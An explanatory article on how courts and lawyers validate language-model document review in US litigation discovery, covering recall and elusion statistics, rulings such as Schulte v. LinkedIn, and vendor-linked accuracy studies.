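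In large cases, lawyers hired for the project used to read every document under a written review protocol, which serves as a codebook. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2020 case in which handling about 320,000 documents cost $791,700. They also cite a 2012 RAND survey, which found that reading and classifying made up about 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents. Language models now do this reading and classifying, and in some cases a model alone decides which documents are relevant.

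### From keywords to language models

Lawyers had reason to distrust their document searches long before they used AI. In 1985, David Blair and M. E. Maron tested how well experienced legal staff could search a real collection by keyword. The staff believed they were finding at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they found about 20%.

In the 2010s, firms began to use *technology-assisted review*, or TAR, in which a trained classifier ranks documents by how likely they are to be relevant. Early versions finished training before ranking the whole collection. Later versions keep learning as reviewers work and show them the documents currently ranked highest. Reviewers stop when few relevant documents are still turning up, and they leave the rest unread.

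Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, was the first judge to approve technology-assisted review (TAR), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012). He relied on the safeguards around the software, and wrote that courts were unlikely to approve a point for ending the review until the parties had trained the software and verified the results. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), he wrote that it was now "black letter law" that courts would let a party use TAR on its own documents if it wanted to.

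To review documents, a language model needs a prompt describing what is relevant, but no labelled examples. *Guardrails Before Greenlights*, an article by the law firm Winston & Strawn, reported in January 2026 that no authority had yet declared this use of generative AI reasonable. The first federal ruling on the question came that summer.

### Testing the prompt, then the whole result

Ahmadia and colleagues recommend checking a model's work twice, once before the full run and once after it:

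1. Lawyers who know the case write the prompt, try it on a small and varied set of documents, and revise it.
2. Other lawyers label a random sample of about 1,000 documents from the collection. The team compares these labels with the model's and calculates precision, recall and elusion, with their margins of error. If the results fall short of the plan, the team goes back to the prompt.
3. The model labels the whole collection.
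4. At the end, lawyers check a new random sample drawn from everything the team reviewed, including documents that people or other software handled. They label it blind, then look again at any disagreements and log every change.

The first check can catch a bad prompt before the full run, which takes much less work than discovering it afterward. The second check measures what the other side will receive. It is needed because new documents often arrive during a case and lawyers may have overruled some of the machine labels.

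A sample of 1,000 documents gives a useful estimate of recall only if relevant documents are fairly common. If they make up 2% of the collection, the sample will contain only about 20 of them.

Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells aiR for Review, a language-model tool for this work. Their statistics are standard, and some of their examples show how badly a review can go. Their advice on disclosure deserves more caution. They suggest that a party defending its review disclose its method and overall error rates but treat its prompts and detailed error analysis as potentially confidential legal work. A legal argument supports this, since a prompt can reveal how lawyers see their case, but it also suits the companies that buy such tools.

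### Why low elusion can hide a poor search

Many parties check only the documents they plan to discard. They draw a random sample of these and calculate elusion, the share that should have been kept. The test is fairly cheap and covers documents that may never have had a human reader, but the result is easy to misread. An elusion of 5% doesn't mean that the search found 95% of the relevant documents, because elusion is a share of the discarded documents and recall is a share of the relevant ones. The two are related by

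$$\text{recall} = \frac{F}{F + eD}$$

where $F$ is the number of relevant documents the tool selected, $D$ is the number of documents it discarded and $e$ is elusion.

Ahmadia and colleagues describe a collection of 1,000,000 documents, of which 100,000 are relevant. The tool selects 100,000 documents with a precision of 55%, so it finds 55,000 relevant ones. It discards the other 900,000, of which 5%, or 45,000, are relevant. Recall is therefore 55,000 out of 100,000, or 55%. The other side would receive little more than half of the documents it was entitled to, even though 95% of the discarded documents were irrelevant.

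Two more of their examples show how little elusion reveals on its own.

| Documents in the collection | Share relevant | Documents selected | Elusion | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 100,000 | 5% | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 25% | about 280,000 | 4.3% | 87.5% |
| 500,000 | 2% | 8,500 | 0.67% | 67% |

The first two searches have similar elusion but very different recall. The third search misses one-third of the relevant documents, yet it has by far the lowest elusion because there were so few relevant documents to find.

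The 67% figure is also very uncertain. Lawyers checked 1,500 of the 491,500 discarded documents and found ten relevant ones. The 95% interval for elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, runs from about 0.35% to 1.2%, or between 1,720 and 5,900 missed documents. Ahmadia and colleagues subtract these numbers from an estimated total of 10,000 relevant documents, so recall could be from 41% to 83%.

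They treat the total of 10,000 as exact, although it also comes from a sample. A party can avoid relying on it by checking some of the 8,500 selected documents too. If that check showed that about 6,700 were relevant, recall would lie between roughly 53% and 80%. That is still a wide range, and narrowing it much further would mean reading several thousand more discarded documents. (If the lawyers had found no relevant documents at all, they could have used the rule of three instead.)

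### Relevant documents that an elusion test cannot find

An elusion test looks for missed relevant documents only in a sample of the unread ones. In a review where the software keeps learning, people read the documents most likely to be relevant and reject some relevant ones by mistake. The test can't detect these mistakes because the rejected documents have already been read.

Douglas Forrest, who has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in several large cases, gives an invented example in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*.

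| | People marked relevant | People marked irrelevant | Nobody read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Checked | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant among those checked | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

A party that sampled only the unread documents would assume that the reviewers had made no mistakes. It would divide 250,000 by 330,000 and report a recall of 76%. With all three samples, recall is 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

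Forrest chose numbers that make the gap look dramatic, but he also cites a 2024 study in which O'Halloran, Grossman and colleagues found large gaps using 169,000 documents from a real review. In the five comparisons he lists, the elusion method overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points. In one, it gave 91% where the fuller method gave 55%.

Several courts have required the fuller method. Maura Grossman, one of the researchers behind that study, wrote the 2018 order in the *Broiler Chicken* price-fixing litigation as a court-appointed special master. The order required samples of the same three kinds and sizes as in Forrest's example. In 2024, the court handling passengers' sexual assault claims against Uber rejected the company's proposal to rely on an elusion sample and required the three samples instead. Uber also had to disclose its recall and the share of relevant documents, though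 Ahmadia and colleagues note that the court set no minimum for either. In 2025, the judge in the *Insulin Pricing* litigation also followed *Broiler Chicken*. She was reluctant to impose the other side's methods on a party, but feared that the defendant's proposal would produce "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations".

This objection is much weaker when a language model makes every decision, because people haven't rejected a separate set of documents. A sample of the discarded documents then covers all the model's omissions. But parties often run a keyword search first and give the model only the results. If the keywords find 50% of the relevant documents and the model finds 70% of those, the whole process finds 35%. Measuring the loss from the keyword search requires sampling the documents it excluded.

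### Schulte v. LinkedIn

LinkedIn used this combination in the case that produced the first federal ruling. Paying subscribers had accused it of monopolising the market for professional networking. In May 2026, LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs 25 search strings and told them that it would use Relativity aiR to review the documents the strings found. The strings left 204,444 documents to review. When the plaintiffs asked for more detail, LinkedIn explained that it had used no training examples and that the tool was making the final relevance decisions. People were checking samples from each category of result.

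The plaintiffs asked the court to stop LinkedIn from filtering with search strings and to make it run the tool on all the files of 19 employees. They also asked for its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the results. In an order filed on 1 July 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused every request.

eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her reasons at length. On the search strings, the plaintiffs had objected to filtering in general without showing that these 25 were too narrow. Running the tool on everything would also have been a heavy burden, since two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes. She told the parties to discuss the strings and allowed the plaintiffs to come back if they couldn't agree.

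She refused the error measures for two reasons. First, an earlier order in the case required each party to disclose only that it would use technology-assisted review. She counted the language model as a form of such review, so LinkedIn had already done more than the order required. Second, courts disfavour "discovery on discovery", meaning demands to investigate how the other side searched its files. A party making such a demand has to point to a "specific deficiency" in what it received, and the plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents under review.

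*Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026), an article from the law firm DLA Piper, calls this the first federal ruling to accept generative AI for final relevance decisions. Peck, the judge in *Da Silva Moore*, now works at the firm and co-wrote the article. But as ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out, the plaintiffs never challenged that use of the tool, and the order doesn't bind other courts. Judge Beeler did not assess how many relevant documents the tool missed, so the ruling is not evidence that the tool works well.

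Law firms mostly welcomed the decision. In *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026) say that LinkedIn's use of the tool was defensible because of the process around it, including sampling and validation. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) argues that a language model needs no new rules because it is just another tool in an established workflow.

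That argument is sound for measurement, since precision and recall mean the same thing whatever produced the labels, but it is weaker on disclosure. Ahmadia and colleagues say that openness about quality checks helped persuade judges to accept the older technology when the other side distrusted it. In *Schulte*, the plaintiffs knew that checks were taking place but never saw the results. To get the error measures, they needed evidence that documents were missing, but only LinkedIn held the data that would show how many were missing.

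A party in this position has to look for gaps in what it received. Forrest suggests looking for emails that mention an attachment nobody produced, periods when a busy employee seems to have written nothing, and documents that turn up in a regulator's files but not in the production. Language models make such searches much cheaper. The searches work best for documents that leave a trace elsewhere, so a private note that nobody mentioned or forwarded would probably stay hidden.

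### What parties can agree in advance

A week after *Schulte*, another magistrate judge in the same district signed an order requiring far more disclosure in *James v. Cerebras Systems*. Both sides had agreed to its terms. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), each party must disclose the model and version it uses, any filtering before the model runs, and all its prompts. Each must also report changes to a prompt within three business days and check a random sample of the documents the AI excludes. The parties expect elusion to be no more than 3%.

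Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) concludes that a party should ask for such terms at the start of a case. The *Broiler Chicken*, *Uber* and *Insulin Pricing* orders are consistent with this conclusion, because those courts were deciding how parties would validate their reviews, while the *Schulte* plaintiffs wanted more than an existing order required.

The choice of measure matters as much as the timing. In a collection where 2% of documents are relevant, a tool that discarded everything would have an elusion of 2%, well within the *Cerebras* limit. A party negotiating an order should therefore ask for recall with its margin of error, the underlying counts, and a sample of the documents the search terms excluded.

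### What human reviewers miss

Supporters of machine review point out that human review was never very accurate. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Grossman and Gordon Cormack in which human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents. Lawyers rarely tested traditional reviews, so nobody knew how much most of them had missed. It would be odd to reject a model because it found only 80% of the relevant documents, but accept an unmeasured human review that might have found half.

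Two studies have compared language models with human teams directly, and Relativity has a commercial interest in both. In *Beyond the Bar*, Omrani, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on a live lawsuit with about 134,000 documents. Most of the researchers worked for Relativity or the consultancy Redgrave Data, and the test was part of developing a commercial product. GPT-4 received the instructions that senior lawyers had written at the start of the case, but not what the human reviewers learned as they worked. Its recall was 96% and its precision 60%. Ahmadia and colleagues give the human reviewers' recall as about 55%.

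The size of that gap is doubtful, because the senior lawyers who decided which labels were correct could see both the human labels and GPT-4's output. GPT-4 was instructed to quote passages and explain its reasoning, which may have drawn the lawyers towards its answers, as its suggestions drew the crowd workers in the New York experiment. Senior lawyers may be harder to sway, but a blind comparison would have shown whether they were.

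The second study, by Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave, did use a blind check. They used 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that Relativity aiR found 88% of the relevant documents, while a team of 24 people using Relativity's older learning software found 64%. An expert set the standard for both figures by reading a random sample of the whole collection without seeing the earlier labels.

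Relativity distributes the study on its website, and its *Putting Gen AI to the Test* calls the study independent and highlights a reduction of about 98% in lawyers' reviewing time. A company that provides review services also took part, and Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) describes its role as neutral. The study is better designed than the GPT-4 study, but it covers one collection and depends on one expert's reading. Relevant documents were also scarce, which makes any estimate of recall less certain.

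The study also supports the critics of elusion tests. Forrest quotes its finding that the human team's recall was 100% when estimated from an elusion sample, because none of the sampled documents that the software had set aside was relevant. The blind check gave a recall of 64%. Reviewers had read the missed documents and wrongly rejected them.

The evidence of human error supports using models, but it also weakens any check that assumes the human reviewers were right. One such check is the final sample in Ahmadia and colleagues' protocol, which is only as reliable as the labels lawyers give it. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend reviewers who know the subject, which usually means lawyers in complex cases.

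### Whether recall and precision are enough

At a conference in 2026, Peck judged a mock hearing and ruled that generative AI review was defensible because of its validation statistics. Neil Cameron, who writes about legal technology, doubts that better sampling would settle the matter. He objects in *Legalweek’s GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded* that recall and precision measure retrieval, not interpretation, so they don't show whether a model's summaries are faithful or its reasons for withholding a document are correct. He adds that the same prompt can give materially different results an hour later.

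The first objection applies mainly to summaries and other work beyond relevance labels. Deciding whether a document falls within a request already requires interpretation, and a blind check by lawyers tests the model's decisions directly. A party that also uses a model to identify privileged documents needs to check those labels separately. Ahmadia and colleagues say that differences between runs are minor and that models agree with themselves more than human teams do. A party can test this on its own documents by running the prompt twice on the check sample.

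Cameron also complains that lawyers have adopted these tools without independent tests. Researchers ran public comparisons of the earlier technology through the TREC Legal Track, but he says nothing equivalent existed for generative AI. Such a benchmark would help buyers choose a tool and rely less on studies linked to its seller. Each case would still need its own check, because every lawsuit has its own definition of relevance.

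Recall also gives every relevant document equal weight. A tool that finds 95 routine meeting invitations and misses five emails in which executives discuss fixing prices has a recall of 95%. Ahmadia and colleagues therefore advise lawyers to read the relevant documents found in the sample of discarded documents and look for a pattern, whatever the overall figures are. They also cite a 2023 order in *BCBSM v. Walgreen* that asked for an estimate of both the number and the importance of the missed documents.

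### Why courts ask for a reasonable process

American courts don't require a party to find every relevant document. In a 2014 case about mortgage securities, a federal judge wrote that "no one could or should expect perfection from this process". Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits discovery to what is proportional to the needs of the case. Judges weigh the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. A lawyer who signs a response certifies that it is reasonable given similar factors.

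Judges also generally let a party choose how to search its own files, because it knows them best. Without some limit on challenges to the search, a wealthy litigant could overwhelm its opponent with disputes about sampling. The parties have other ways to establish the facts, such as questioning witnesses and getting documents from third parties.

A scientific estimate has to meet a different standard from a document search in a lawsuit. A judge might reasonably accept the search with a recall of 67% and an interval of 41% to 83% in a modest employment dispute, where reading several thousand more documents could cost more than they were likely to be worth. The same result might be unacceptable in a patent case that depended on a few technical documents. A researcher who wanted to report how many relevant documents the company held would have to publish that uncertainty, even if checking more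 documents to reduce it was too expensive.

The difference also matters when someone treats documents from a lawsuit as data. Suppose an expert witness counts how often a company's managers discussed a safety defect before and after a product recall. If the review tool found 80% of the relevant messages from the earlier years and 50% from the later ones, perhaps because the managers had switched from email to shorter chat messages, discussion would seem to have dropped even if it had stayed the same. The comparison would be wrong even if a judge found the search reasonable. The expert would need a random check sample from each period, drawn from the company's whole collection and not only from the documents it handed over.
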